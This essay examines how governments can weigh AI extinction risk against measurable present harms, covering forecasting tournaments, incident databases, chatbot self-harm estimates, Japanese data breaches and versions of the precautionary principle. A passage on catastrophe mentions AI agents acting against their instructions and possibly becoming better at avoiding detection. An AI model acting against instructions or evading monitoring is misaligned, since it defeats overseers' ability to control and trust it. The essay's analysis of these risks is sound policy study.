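By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate, and that accuracy had close to no correlation with beliefs about existential risk. Participants with high reciprocal scores did give lower estimates of the risk, but those scores measure how well participants predicted each other's forecasts. Superforecasters had higher reciprocal scores, possibly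 because they are a fairly small social group who have often discussed forecasts together.

With no record to correct them, systematic errors could persist. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect most of the errors exaggerate the danger. People often become AI researchers because they believe AI will change the world, and the forecasting community overlaps with groups already worried about extinction. The logarithmic score may add to the problem. Its penalty for giving a probability of zero to something that happens is infinite, while the penalty for guessing 1% instead of 0.01% is tiny, so an unsure forecaster does better to guess high.

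The tournament's participants also underestimated AI progress, which is evidence of error in the other direction. In July 2025 AI systems achieved a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. The superforecasters, who gave lower estimates of extinction risk, were therefore also more mistaken about how fast AI would improve. This weakens any presumption that errors inflate the risk, though it doesn't show that their extinction estimates were too low, because fast progress need not be dangerous.

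Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge reasons why forecasters might also underestimate the risk, but set them aside because they find them less persuasive and think the burden of proof falls on people who want to restrict others' freedom. But who must justify a policy has no bearing on how likely a catastrophe is. Narayanan and Kapoor also write that restrictions on AI development are likely to increase existential risk. A reader commenting on the essay asks how they can be confident of this if nobody can estimate that risk reliably.

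## What can be measured about present harms

Nobody can check a forecast of human extinction in time to learn from it, but people can count data breaches and wrongful arrests once they have happened. A count alone does not tell a government how much effort a harm deserves, however. Officials also need to know how often people were exposed to it, how much of it AI caused, and how bad it was. One way to combine these quantities is:

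harm caused by AI = E × r × a × s

Here E is the exposure, the number of occasions on which harm could have occurred, such as miles driven or conversations held. The rate r is the number of cases of harm per occasion, so E × r is the total number of cases. The fraction a is the share of those cases that would not have happened without AI, and s is their average severity. An error of a factor of ten in any one of the four makes the result wrong by a factor of ten.

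### Counting cases

Most counts of AI incidents come from two public databases. Volunteers submit news articles and other documents to the AI Incident Database, and editors decide what to include. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which uses language models to sort news stories. The AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual review of the field. The OECD monitor's count reached 435 in January 2026 alone.

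*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes six filters that an incident must pass to appear in an incident database. Somebody must be able to detect the harm, recognise that AI was involved, keep a record, and get that record to someone who will report it. The database must then pick up the report, and the incident must fit its definitions. If half of the incidents that reach each filter pass it, 1.6% of all incidents enter the database. If 60% pass each filter, 4.7% do, so the count triples without any change in the amount of harm.

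A shocking chatbot reply to an American user is likely to get through the filters, while slow or diffuse harm to poor people in a remote region is not. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compares 1,901 incidents with what companies disclosed to investors, and reports that OpenAI is linked to more incidents than any company in its sample except Alphabet, Google's parent. Some of that number must reflect how many people use OpenAI's products and how closely journalists follow the company.

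Press attention also changes over time. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) notes that public interest in AI increases the number of reports, while familiarity makes each incident less newsworthy. The paper suggests that under-reporting is the much larger effect. AI companies publish their own figures, but these can include harms the companies prevented, for example by banning an account.

Databases can overcount too. The OECD monitor groups articles that appear within four days of each other, so it may count a later article about the same event as a new incident. Mengesha and colleagues searched it for American cases in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 77 matching entries for 2025, but three remained after they removed duplicates and articles about the problem in general.

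Self-driving cars are a rare case in which an incident database can be compared with a nearly complete record, because California requires companies that test them on public roads to report every collision within ten days. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares these reports with the AI Incident Database from January 2019 to February 2025. The database never had more than four incidents in a month, while the state received as many as 22 collision reports. The correlation between the two series was 0.123, where 1 means they rise and fall together perfectly. Allowing for delays in press coverage raised it only to 0.199, which could still be chance.

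On this evidence, news-based counts are almost useless for telling whether collisions rose or fell in a given month. They may work better for deaths, which journalists are less likely to ignore than minor damage.

### Finding the exposure

California also requires companies to report how many miles their cars drive. Between December 2020 and November 2024, incidents in the database stayed roughly flat while incidents per million miles fell, although Abraham and colleagues could not rule out that the fall was due to chance. Without the mileage, nobody could tell whether a fleet was becoming more dangerous or just driving more.

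Few other uses of AI have such a record. For facial recognition, Mengesha and colleagues cite an American Civil Liberties Union report of more than a dozen wrongful arrests and a news story that police searches with one system, Clearview AI, doubled in 2023. If wrongful arrests had grown by half over the same period, each search would have been less likely to lead to one, even though the total had risen. A regulator might reasonably care about both the risk per search and the total number of wrongful arrests, but they call for different responses.

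Exposure also makes a large difference to estimates of harm to chatbot users. Mengesha and colleagues estimated how often chatbots in the United States gave harmful replies to people who sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They counted a reply as harmful if it encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. No company publishes that number, so they built it up in steps:

1. They estimated how many Americans use any chatbot in a given week from ChatGPT's user numbers, its share of web traffic and the proportion of its users who are American. The result rose from about 34 million in January 2024 to about 243 million in December 2025.
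2. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Applying this to all chatbots gives about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.
3. OpenAI had also compared how well its models handled such conversations. From this, the researchers estimated that about 60% of replies were unsatisfactory until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.
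4. Multiplying these figures and adding up the months gives about 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

The number of harmful conversations rose by about two-thirds, but the number of relevant conversations tripled, so the harmful share fell from 60% to about 33%.

On the same assumptions, chatbots mishandled about 31,000 conversations a week in January 2024 (34 million × 0.15% × 60%) and about 29,000 a week in December 2025 (243 million × 0.15% × 8%). The weekly number must have peaked around the middle of 2025 and then fallen steeply as OpenAI's models improved, but a government looking only at the annual totals would conclude that the problem was still growing. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect a rise and fall within a single period.

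The estimate also relies heavily on data from one company. It applies OpenAI's figure from October 2025 to every chatbot over two years, although chatbots that play characters are popular with teenagers and may behave quite differently. OpenAI tested its models on conversations that it called challenging, so 60% may be too high for more typical ones. Mengesha and colleagues allowed for such errors and estimated a 59% chance that exposure had risen while harm per conversation had fallen, and a 10% chance that both had risen. In the remaining cases, the trend was too weak to classify.

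Even if this figure were exact, it would count bad replies, not injuries. The news-based search found three cases of serious harm in 2025, while the estimate was 4 million harmful conversations. The number of people chatbots left worse off is probably between the two. A full account would also subtract the people chatbots helped.

Discrimination is sometimes easier to measure, because researchers can compare how a system treats different groups. Obermeyer and colleagues found racial bias in the American health care algorithm without waiting for a patient to complain or a journalist to notice. There was also little doubt that the algorithm produced the biased scores, though measuring how much they damaged anyone's health would require more data.

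### Attributing the harm to AI

For most harms, the role of AI is much less clear. Japan's recent data breaches are a good example because the count itself is unusually good. Companies there must report leaks of personal data within three to five days of discovering them. The Personal Information Protection Commission's *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* (2026), a summary by the country's privacy regulator, gives the number of reports that involved unauthorised access:

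| Period in 2026 | Reports | Reports per day |
|---|---|---|
| April | 166 | 5.5 |
| May | 163 | 5.3 |
| June | 185 | 6.2 |
| July | 212 | 6.8 |
| August | 235 | 7.6 |
| September | 303 | 10.1 |
| 1–16 October | 830 | 51.9 |

Each month in the spring had fewer than 200 reports, or less than 6.7 a day. Early October therefore had at least 45 more reports a day than the spring. Compared with September, the increase was still about 42 a day.

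Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) links many of the breaches to AI tools that are good at finding weaknesses in computer systems. Japan's National Cybersecurity Office thinks attackers probably used AI to research their targets and break in, according to ScanNetSecurity's *今後も同種のサイバー攻撃続く恐れ 標的調査や侵害にAI使用の可能性* (2026). Neither article gives a figure for how many of the breaches AI caused.

As a purely hypothetical example, if AI caused between 20% and 80% of the excess, it would account for between 9 and 36 reports a day, a fourfold range. Investigating the attacks would narrow this range only partly, because an attacker who used AI might have broken in without it, perhaps a few weeks later.

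The count at least sets an upper limit, since AI cannot have caused more than the total number of extra reports, whatever anyone believes about its role. No comparable count limits estimates of extinction risk.

The ceiling applies to reports, though, and the number of attacks could be quite different. If a company hires a contractor to handle its data, both may report the same leak. Jiji Press's *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026) describes a 13 November attack on a customer-data service, KARTE, that led to breaches affecting about 2,200 companies. If each company filed a report, that one attack would produce more reports than the regulator received from April to mid-October.

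Publicity may also have increased reporting. A government minister spoke about the leaks on 6 October, and officials warned businesses on 9 October, in the middle of the period the regulator counted. Some companies may have checked their systems as a result and found older breaches.

Comparing October with the spring could also leave out part of AI's effect. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) reports 1,256 cases of unauthorised access in the whole of the previous fiscal year, or about 105 a month. By the spring, the monthly number was already more than 60% higher, and AI may have caused some of that increase.

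The trend even depends on which breaches officials include. Jiji Press' *Japan Logs over 19,000 Personal Data Breaches in FY 2025* reports that notifications of all kinds, including those from government agencies, fell from 21,007 to 19,417 in the year to March 2026. MLex's *Japan sees rise in data-breach notifications in April-June, PPC says* (2026) reports a rise in the next three months, with 6,101 notifications. Companies directly filed only 514 reports of unauthorised access in those months, so someone watching the broader category would have had little chance of noticing a change in cyberattacks.

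### Weighing severity

A leak of ten email addresses and a leak of a million medical records each count as one case. Of Japan's 830 reports in early October, 588 involved no more than 100,000 people each and 45 involved more. The other 197 gave no number. The regulator also estimated that the leaks since April had affected 260 million people, about twice Japan's population, but that total counts many people several times. None of these figures measures how much money the leaks cost anyone or how much distress they caused.

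Incident databases have the same gap. *Whose Risks Count?* could not determine whether the incidents missing from companies' disclosures had cost the companies nothing or had cost them money they did not disclose. Harm to the public is often even harder to find.

A count of deepfake incidents can be a poor measure of the harm deepfakes cause. Abraham and colleagues found 296 deepfake incidents in the AI Incident Database between March 2017 and September 2025, but one entry can describe a single fake or hundreds. The researchers used the number of programmers who had bookmarked eight popular deepfake tools on GitHub, a website for sharing software, as a proxy for exposure. After adjusting for this and for media attention, they dated a lasting rise in deepfake incidents to March 2022, about a year before the raw count rose sharply. However, bookmarks are a weak proxy for the number of fakes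 people make, and they don't measure the number of victims.

Mengesha and colleagues recommend surveys for measuring sexual deepfakes made without the subject's consent, because the practice is now common enough for surveys to detect. Surveys can reach victims who never told a journalist or the police. They also let researchers ask victims what happened afterwards, which is information missing from a count of news stories.

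People can easily mistake a count of incidents for stronger evidence. Abraham and colleagues describe a blog post in which the AI Incident Database called deepfake fraud "a default business model". Four days later, the *Guardian* reported in a headline that a "study" had found such fraud taking place on an industrial scale.

Comparing different harms also requires a common scale. Even with better counts, a government still has to decide how many leaked passwords are as bad as one sexual deepfake or one wrongful arrest.

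Premise 3 also requires an estimate of how much a programme would reduce the harm. Abraham and colleagues made a rare attempt at this. They found that deepfake incidents fell relative to their model's predictions after a TikTok policy of August 2020, while later measures such as the EU AI Act had no such effect. They suggest this is because platforms can block fakes, whereas laws are hard to enforce against anonymous users of free software. The result is plausible, but it rests on a small number of cases because few deepfake incidents were on record in 2020.

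### Present harms that resist counting

Mengesha and colleagues decline to estimate a harm if experts cannot agree or if the plausible range spans more than two orders of magnitude, a factor of 100. Published estimates of existential risk are too far apart to meet this standard. But when the researchers applied their method to cyberattacks and deepfake scams, which people often cite as harms that governments can measure, they could not classify the trend in either. Attackers do not disclose how many people they target, and hardly anyone reports a failed scam.

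Gradual harms are even harder to measure. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) examines 1,331 AI incidents involving children and warns that harms such as dependence on a chatbot or subtle persuasion rarely produce an event that anyone can report. It also found that every account in the records came through journalists, lawyers, regulators or companies, and none came directly from a child.

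Damage to public trust is hard to measure at every step. It is unclear what would count as a case. Almost everyone encounters AI-generated material, so there is no unexposed group for comparison. Trust in governments and newspapers also rises and falls for reasons unrelated to AI. The worst effects may appear only later, for example when people ignore a genuine warning about an epidemic because they assume it is fake.

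The harm from concentration of power is hard to measure for a different reason. Researchers can measure a company's share of the AI market or its spending on lobbying, but the harm is that other people lose the ability to resist what the company wants, and this may not become visible until they try. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists the erosion of trust in information and the concentration of power among risks that build up gradually, and notes that responsibility for such risks is spread over many actors. That makes it hard to say whose conduct a regulator should record.

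In other fields, some harms can be assessed by measuring a proxy. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (Fry, 2025) describes how European meat inspectors assess the risk to public health by testing for bacteria such as *Salmonella*. There is no comparable test for trust. Fry argues that some uses of AI involve such deep uncertainty that nobody can calculate the probability or size of the harm, and that choosing which risks to assess involves a judgment about whose interests matter.

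Mengesha and colleagues imagine a credit-scoring system in a country where few people speak English. It penalises residents of certain postcodes, but no victim can afford to sue and no journalist investigates. The lender eventually replaces the system, and nobody identifies the pattern. A ministry that funded work only on harms with reliable figures would do nothing for these people, even though the harm to them is as real and current as the harm from a data breach.

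Prioritising measurable problems lets voters see whether the money achieved anything and leaves officials less exposed to lobbying by whoever tells the most alarming story. But people with money, lawyers and access to the press are more likely to appear in the figures, so setting priorities by the figures favours them. Funding surveys of people the databases miss would reduce this bias, although it would not help much with harms involving power or trust.

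### What present incidents can show about catastrophe

Some records of present incidents are also relevant to extreme risk. AI developers have published cases in which AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) acted against their instructions. These cases are evidence that AI systems do not always do what people ask.

The existence of published cases is much more informative than their number, which depends on how many tasks agents carried out and how closely developers watched them. A developer with better monitoring may report more incidents than a careless competitor whose agents behave worse. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) adds that public databases mostly hold general descriptions, so outsiders learn little about what caused an incident, and that they cannot study reports that developers keep private.

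New laws will do little to change this. According to Mengesha and colleagues, California requires a handful of leading developers to report catastrophic harms, security breaches and losses of control, but does not require anyone to publish the reports. Under the EU AI Act, reports of serious incidents go to different authorities, and no one has to combine or release them. The incidents most relevant to extreme risk may therefore be among the hardest for outside researchers to count.

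A complete record would still cover only part of the path to a catastrophe. For a single task, the probability could be broken down like this:

P(catastrophe) = P(agent acts against instructions) × P(nobody stops it in time) × P(catastrophe follows)

Each factor after the first assumes that the previous steps have happened. The number of agent incidents per task helps estimate the first factor. The main evidence on the other two combined is that no recorded incident has ended in catastrophe. Suppose developers had recorded 20 agent incidents, each with a 14% chance of catastrophe. There would still be about a 5% chance that none ended in catastrophe. Twenty incidents without a catastrophe therefore do little to exclude a risk just under 14% per incident. Excluding a risk of 0.1% at the same 5% threshold would take about 3,000 incidents without one.

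Even 3,000 safe outcomes would be evidence only about agents and safeguards like those in the record. A more capable agent might be harder to stop. Researchers have found no relationship, like the one for asteroid impacts, that would let them extrapolate from an agent that ignores an instruction to one that takes control of a country. Extinction caused by AI therefore still lacks a reference class.

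Changes in the rate at which agents break instructions would be more useful. If the rate per task rose as agents became more capable, with monitoring held constant, that would be a reason to worry about the next generation. A falling rate would be mildly reassuring, though it could also mean agents had become better at avoiding detection.

According to Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions can combine to cause a collapse. If this is right, data breaches and deepfakes may be early steps towards one, and counts of such ordinary harms are more directly relevant to existential risk. The disruptions can also reinforce each other. For instance, leaked personal data makes a fraudster's deepfake call more convincing, but a database that lists the leak and the call as separate incidents won't show the connection.

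The hypothesis depends on a threshold beyond which society can no longer recover. Kasirzadeh suggests setting it using risk assessments, historical precedents, expert opinion and continual monitoring, but does not give a value. Without one, researchers cannot tell from a rising number of incidents how close a collapse is. Societies also repair damage, so a thousand breaches that companies fix within a week may weaken a country less than ten that they never fix.

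To test the accumulative hypothesis, researchers would need to record both how often disruptions happen and how long banks, hospitals, courts and public services take to recover from each one. If recovery took longer as disruptions became more frequent, the hypothesis would look more plausible. Quick recoveries would count against it, at least for disruptions of the size seen so far.

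## Acting as a precaution without a probability

According to Premise 2, a government may have good reason to guard against a danger even though nobody can say how likely it is. Waiting for proof has sometimes been a mistake. Regulators disregarded early signs that asbestos caused lung disease because scientists had not proved the connection, and by the time scientists proved it, it was often too late to prevent severe damage. The *precautionary principle* is a family of rules for avoiding this mistake by allowing or requiring protection against serious harm before anyone has established its probability.

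### Harm, evidence and response

A precautionary rule has to specify how serious a harm must be to trigger it, how much evidence of the danger is enough, and how to respond. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* describes the economist Alan Randall's template for such a rule: when evidence stronger than E suggests that an activity poses a threat worse than T, use a remedy stronger than R. People who support the precautionary principle can disagree widely about where to set these thresholds. One may want to ban anything that might damage health, while another wants a warning label on things that might kill millions.

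The weak version of the precautionary principle, set out in the United Nations' 1992 Rio Declaration, only bars governments from using a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. Some critics call this trivial because everyone already accepts it. The philosopher Daniel Steel replies that it rules out any decision method that leads to inaction whenever probabilities are missing. For example, an agency that may regulate only after calculating a net expected benefit could never finish the calculation for human extinction, so it would never act on that risk.

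The strong version of the precautionary principle puts the burden of proof on the developer. About 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists drafted a well-known example at the Wingspread conference in 1998. Developers have to show that an activity meets some agreed standard of safety, though not that it is absolutely safe. This gives them a reason to study its dangers.

The strong version amounts to a ban if its standard is a probability that nobody can establish. An AI company can test whether its latest model helps people break into computers, but it cannot show that the model's successors have less than a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction, for the same reasons that its critics cannot show that the chance is higher. Tomasik, in *Precautionary Principle vs. Expected Values*, warns that a heavily one-sided burden of proof leads to extreme conclusions whichever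 side carries it. Tomasik prefers to compare expected values, and thinks that this still justifies great caution about new and transformative technologies, but the comparison requires the missing probability.

Lawyers also disagree about whether the principle permits governments to act or obliges them to. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that international law already obliges states to regulate AI because of the risk of extinction. It relies partly on a 2011 opinion from a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea about companies working on the deep seabed. The chamber held that states sponsoring such companies must take "all appropriate measures" to prevent damage if there are "plausible indications of potential risks", even where the science is insufficient. Extending this duty to AI is controversial because some lawyers think the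 principle covers only the environment. Even if it applies to AI, the word "appropriate" leaves open how much a state has to do.

### Big bang, low bar

In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price argues that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. A simple formula captures the idea. If a precaution costs C and would prevent a fraction e of a loss L, it is worth taking when the probability p of the loss satisfies:

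p > C / (e × L)

A $100 device that would certainly save a $200,000 house from fire is worth buying if the chance of a fire is above 1 in 2,000. For a $2 million house, that minimum chance falls to 1 in 20,000. Price's slogan covers only the size of the loss, but the device's cost and reliability matter as much. If the device costs twice as much or works only half the time, the minimum chance doubles.

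Price adds that wrongly dismissing a real danger of extinction would be worse than any wasted precaution. He borrows a comparison from the philosopher Heather Douglas. Emergency rooms treat many people for heart attacks they are not having, because missing a real one is so much worse. Criminal courts do the opposite, letting some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. Price therefore thinks that people who want to set the danger of extinction aside need to be extremely confident, and have to allow for the chance that they are mistaken.

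His main example is the *Challenger* launch. The day before the launch, engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the seals in the shuttle's booster rockets, warned that the seals might fail in freezing weather. Thiokol's managers first recommended a delay, then overruled their engineers after NASA officials objected. The shuttle exploded and killed its crew of seven. NASA's managers told the official inquiry that they aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, or one expected loss in about 270 years of daily launches. The physicist Richard Feynman, who wrote an appendix to the inquiry's report, found that NASA's engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100.

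The right decision about the launch did not require resolving that thousandfold disagreement. The engineers had identified a specific fault, and waiting for a warmer day would have cost little. People worried about AI cannot point to a comparable fault, and some of the precautions they propose would be expensive. Price acknowledges other differences. The engineers had designed the system whose failure they predicted, and NASA had procedures for hearing their advice, whereas governments are still creating institutions to judge warnings about AI.

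Price uses the risk of commercial flight as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that could threaten the species. With about 100,000 flights a day and three serious accidents a year, that risk is roughly 1 in 10 million per flight. The superforecasters' median estimate for extinction by AI before 2100, 0.38%, is 38,000 times as high, and even James Fodor's estimate of 0.0005% is 50 times the limit. If Price's limit is right, people can take the danger seriously without settling which of these estimates is best.

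### Avoiding the worst outcome

Price still relies on experts to say roughly how likely a disaster is. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024) considers what regulators should do under Knightian uncertainty, when they cannot assign probabilities to the possible outcomes. One approach is the *maximin* rule, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

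Sunstein takes an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner. Option A will either pay you $100 or get you shot. Option B will either pay you $50 or get you a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the probabilities, B seems sensible, but it would seem foolish if you knew that A was almost certain to pay and B was almost certain to bring the slap.

Gardiner, building on the political philosopher John Rawls, limits the rule to cases that meet four conditions:

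- Nobody has reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
- The people choosing care little about what they could gain beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
- The other options could lead to outcomes that are hard to accept.
- The threats are realistic.

AI fits the third condition well and the first at least roughly, but the second is harder to meet. Sunstein points out that eliminating the worst outcomes from AI would also mean losing extraordinary gains in money, health and safety, and few people are indifferent to those. If a precaution costs almost nothing, the rule is hardly needed, since anyone would pay $1 to remove a possible catastrophe.

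Sunstein therefore replaces the second condition with a comparison. Regulators should ask how much worse the worst outcome is than the alternatives, and what they would lose by avoiding it. Suppose that allowing a new technology could bring anything from a loss of $10 million to a gain of $2 billion a year, and that banning it would bring neither. The ban is the maximin choice, but a country that can easily afford to lose $10 million should probably allow the technology. If the worst outcome were mass death and the best were a slightly cheaper product, the ban would be much more attractive. Regulators can make these judgements without a probability, but they need some idea of how much better or worse each outcome is.

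Sunstein thus thinks the rule makes most sense when one option has a much worse worst case than the others, the possible gains are not hugely different, and caution would not itself cause extremely large losses. His earlier article *Maximin* (2020) also lists situations in which a very bad outcome is fairly likely, or is unlikely but so bad that the expected harm justifies eliminating the risk. The case for the rule in those situations rests on ordinary cost–benefit analysis, which doesn't help when the probability is unknown.

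Economists have objected that only someone infinitely averse to risk would follow maximin. Sunstein answers that this objection assumes the probabilities are known. It would be absurd to give up great wealth to avoid a 0.0001% chance of disaster, but someone who does not know whether the chance is 0.0001% or 60% is in a different position. He also doubts that making a choice shows that someone knows the odds, since dogs make choices about cars and strangers too.

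Sunstein concludes that strong protective measures are reasonable against a genuine catastrophe of unknown probability when waiting to learn more would be imprudent, and he names AI as a possible case. This supports premise 2. It gives much less support to any particular measure, because his conditions depend on what society would give up by adopting it. Requiring developers to report dangerous incidents would sacrifice few of AI's benefits, while a permanent ban on advanced AI could sacrifice most of them.

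### Alien invasions and Pascal's mugging

Narayanan and Kapoor's example of an alien invasion raises a difficulty for Price's argument. If the size of a possible harm is enough to justify precaution, governments should also be preparing for one.

Philosophers call an extreme form of this problem *Pascal's mugging*. A stranger with no weapon demands your wallet and threatens to use magic to kill a thousand people if you refuse. You think there is a one in a thousand trillion chance that the threat is real, so you walk away. The stranger then raises the threat to a billion billion people. If your estimate stays the same, the expected number of deaths from refusing is now 1,000. If you decided on that basis, anyone willing to invent a large enough threat could control what you do.

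Price accepts that this worry is reasonable in general, but replies that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. This reply works only if the estimates deserve some trust, and Narayanan and Kapoor deny that they do.

A better reply is to require evidence that does not depend on the size of the threat. The philosopher David Resnik limits precaution to threats that are plausible as well as serious. Plausible threats have scientific arguments behind them, which we can judge by how well they fit what we already know, whether anything similar has happened before, and how much they explain. The mugger's story fails all of these tests, and adding more victims does not make it more plausible. We have evidence for a threat from AI that we lack for the mugger's story or an approaching alien fleet. Companies are openly trying to build systems that surpass human abilities,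 and developers have recorded agents acting against their instructions.

*What philosophy can tell us about dealing with uncertainty, systemic risk* proposes another limit on the principle. Precaution would settle a question only where there is a risk of ruin, meaning harm that could spread through a whole system and be irreversible, as extinction would be. This excludes everyday dangers such as crossing the road. But the mugger can threaten extinction too, so the requirement for evidence is still needed.

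### How plausible is plausible enough?

Requiring that a threat be plausible seems to bring probability back in. As Sunstein notes, anyone who dismisses a threat as unrealistic has already judged that its probability is very low. Resnik tries to separate plausibility from probability by allowing that a threat can be plausible even if we think it almost impossible. But if the evidence for a threat gives us no information about how likely it is, it is unclear why that evidence should justify spending money.

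The same problem arises in the debate over whether AI systems might be conscious and able to suffer. In *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness*, McClelland (2026) considers a rule of protecting any system whose chance of being able to suffer exceeds some threshold. He objects that the margin of error is too wide to tell which side of the threshold a system is on. The philosopher Jonathan Birch sets no number and asks instead whether the chance would be "irresponsible to ignore", but people who disagree about the chance will probably also disagree about what is irresponsible.

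The best reply is that judging whether a risk exceeds a threshold requires much less information than estimating the risk. A fairground attendant can see that an adult is tall enough for a ride without measuring them. Suppose the threshold for some precaution is a 0.01% chance of extinction by 2100. The median estimates of the tournament's superforecasters (0.38%) and AI experts (3%) are both well above it. If the threshold is 1%, the superforecasters' median is below it and the experts' is above it, so McClelland's objection applies.

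The right threshold depends on the precaution. If two measures would be equally effective, the formula above gives a lower threshold for the one that costs less. The same range of estimates can therefore be enough to justify an incident-reporting rule but not to settle whether a ban is justified.

Accepting this reply means conceding that somebody who thinks the uncertainty is strictly Knightian cannot say that the chance of an AI catastrophe exceeds even a very low threshold. Sunstein thinks strictly Knightian uncertainty is rare, and that regulators can usually at least set bounds on the probability. Premise 2 is easier to defend if "unresolved" means that the probability lies somewhere in a wide range, as long as the bottom of the range is not effectively zero.

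### Precautions that do harm

Precautions can also cause harm. Delaying AI research might delay a medical treatment, and people could die waiting for it. One of Sunstein's examples is aggressive limits on genetically modified crops, which could deprive very poor people of cheap and nutritious food. In an earlier book, he argued that a strong precautionary principle leads to paralysis. If it forbids anything that might endanger health or safety, it forbids both regulating and doing nothing.

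It can even be unclear which choice is the cautious one. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson imagines a lake that is dying for reasons scientists do not fully understand. Adding iron acetate might save it, but would harm the animals that drink there. If the lake dies anyway, adding the chemical will have made things worse. Someone who adds it to try to save the lake and someone who withholds it to avoid the worst outcome could both call their choice a precaution.

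Defenders of the principle have a good answer to the charge that it leads to paralysis. Most versions apply only to severe harms, so the ordinary costs of a regulation don't trigger them. Steel adds a consistency test, under which a version of the principle must not recommend a precaution that it would also forbid. Under this test, a government that fears an AI catastrophe could not adopt a rule that was just as likely to cause one, for instance by leaving development to less careful companies abroad.

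Steel also looked at past cases that critics had called excessive precaution. In many of them, governments had not regulated at all. Where they had, the measures were mostly narrow, did little damage and were fairly easy to reverse. One was a warning label on American products containing the sweetener saccharin. By contrast, delays in responding to real hazards had often caused serious and lasting harm.

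This history favours modest precautions, but it provides little evidence about stopping a technology that many industries want to use. The consistency test is also not much help when experts disagree about whether a restriction raises or lowers the risk of catastrophe, as Narayanan and Kapoor do with many advocates of limits on AI. To apply the test, we would have to estimate the restriction's effect, which is as uncertain as the original danger.

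### One release or all of them

A precautionary rule also has to specify which decisions it covers. Thoma raised this problem in *Time for caution* (2022), and the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh applies it to AI in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle* (2025), a reply to Cappelen and colleagues.

Imagine that each new AI release adds a 0.01% chance of extinction, and that the principle requires caution once the chance reaches 1%. No single release comes close. Since each one also brings real benefits, a regulator who considers them one at a time will approve them all. After 1,000 releases, the chance of extinction is:

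1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%

A regulator who considered all 1,000 releases together would have called for caution. As Vredenburgh points out, the precautionary principle does not tell regulators which view to take. The two views recommend different things, so regulators also cannot look for a choice that is right on both. Even someone who keeps track of the total may never see a good moment to stop, because the threshold is vague and one more release never seems to cross it.

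Price's comparison with aviation also leaves unclear whether a risk of 1 in 10 million applies to each release, each year or the whole future of AI. Over a thousand releases, applying that limit to each one would permit about a thousand times as much total risk as applying it to all of them together.

*What philosophy can tell us about dealing with uncertainty, systemic risk* also argues that someone who keeps taking ruinous risks is certain to be ruined eventually. This is true if the risk stays the same each time, but if it falls quickly enough, the total chance of ruin can stay small. For example, if the first AI release carries a 1% risk and each later one carries half the risk of the one before, the total never reaches 2%. A regulator would need to know whether AI is becoming safer or more dangerous with each release, and by how much.

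The natural response is to apply the principle to a policy covering all releases. Regulators mostly write general rules, and it would be odd to judge a rule by its effect on a single product. Thoma likewise argues that precautionary principles have to constrain choices over time, but warns that people may still procrastinate because thresholds are vague and risks already taken are tempting to ignore.

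A cap on total risk would also require estimating how much risk each release adds. Bank regulators faced a similar problem because no single loan would have looked dangerous enough to stop. After the 2008 financial crisis, they began running *stress tests* instead, which estimate whether banks could survive a severe shock. Vredenburgh suggests developing similar ways to measure how vulnerable society is to AI. Such tests suit the gradual weakening of institutions that Kasirzadeh describes. They would be less useful against a sudden loss of control over a system unlike any that regulators had tested.

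### A threshold is not a ranking

The precautionary principle survives these objections in a limited form. A government can reasonably take affordable precautions against an AI catastrophe if the danger is plausible and the precautions do not create a comparable one. This rule identifies which risks warrant action but does not rank them.

Some versions of the precautionary principle rule out options without determining which of the rest to choose. The philosopher Martin Peterson, for example, proposes removing from consideration any option with a non-zero probability of an outcome worse than some threshold. If every option leaves some chance of extinction, this rule removes them all.

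Sunstein shows what can happen when a government treats a threshold as an order of priority. He imagines a society facing 10, 20 or 1,000 possible catastrophes whose probabilities nobody knows. It also faces an equal number of hazards that are extremely bad but not catastrophic, some with a 90% chance of happening. Eliminating any of these dangers is possible but expensive. If the society follows maximin, it starts with the catastrophes, and may spend all its money on the first one and have none left for the hazards that are very likely to occur.

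Present harms justify action without a precautionary principle. Japan's regulator, for example, does not have to decide whether data breaches are plausible, because they already happen. Since the principle also justifies acting on extinction risk, a ministry still has to decide how to divide its budget between the two.

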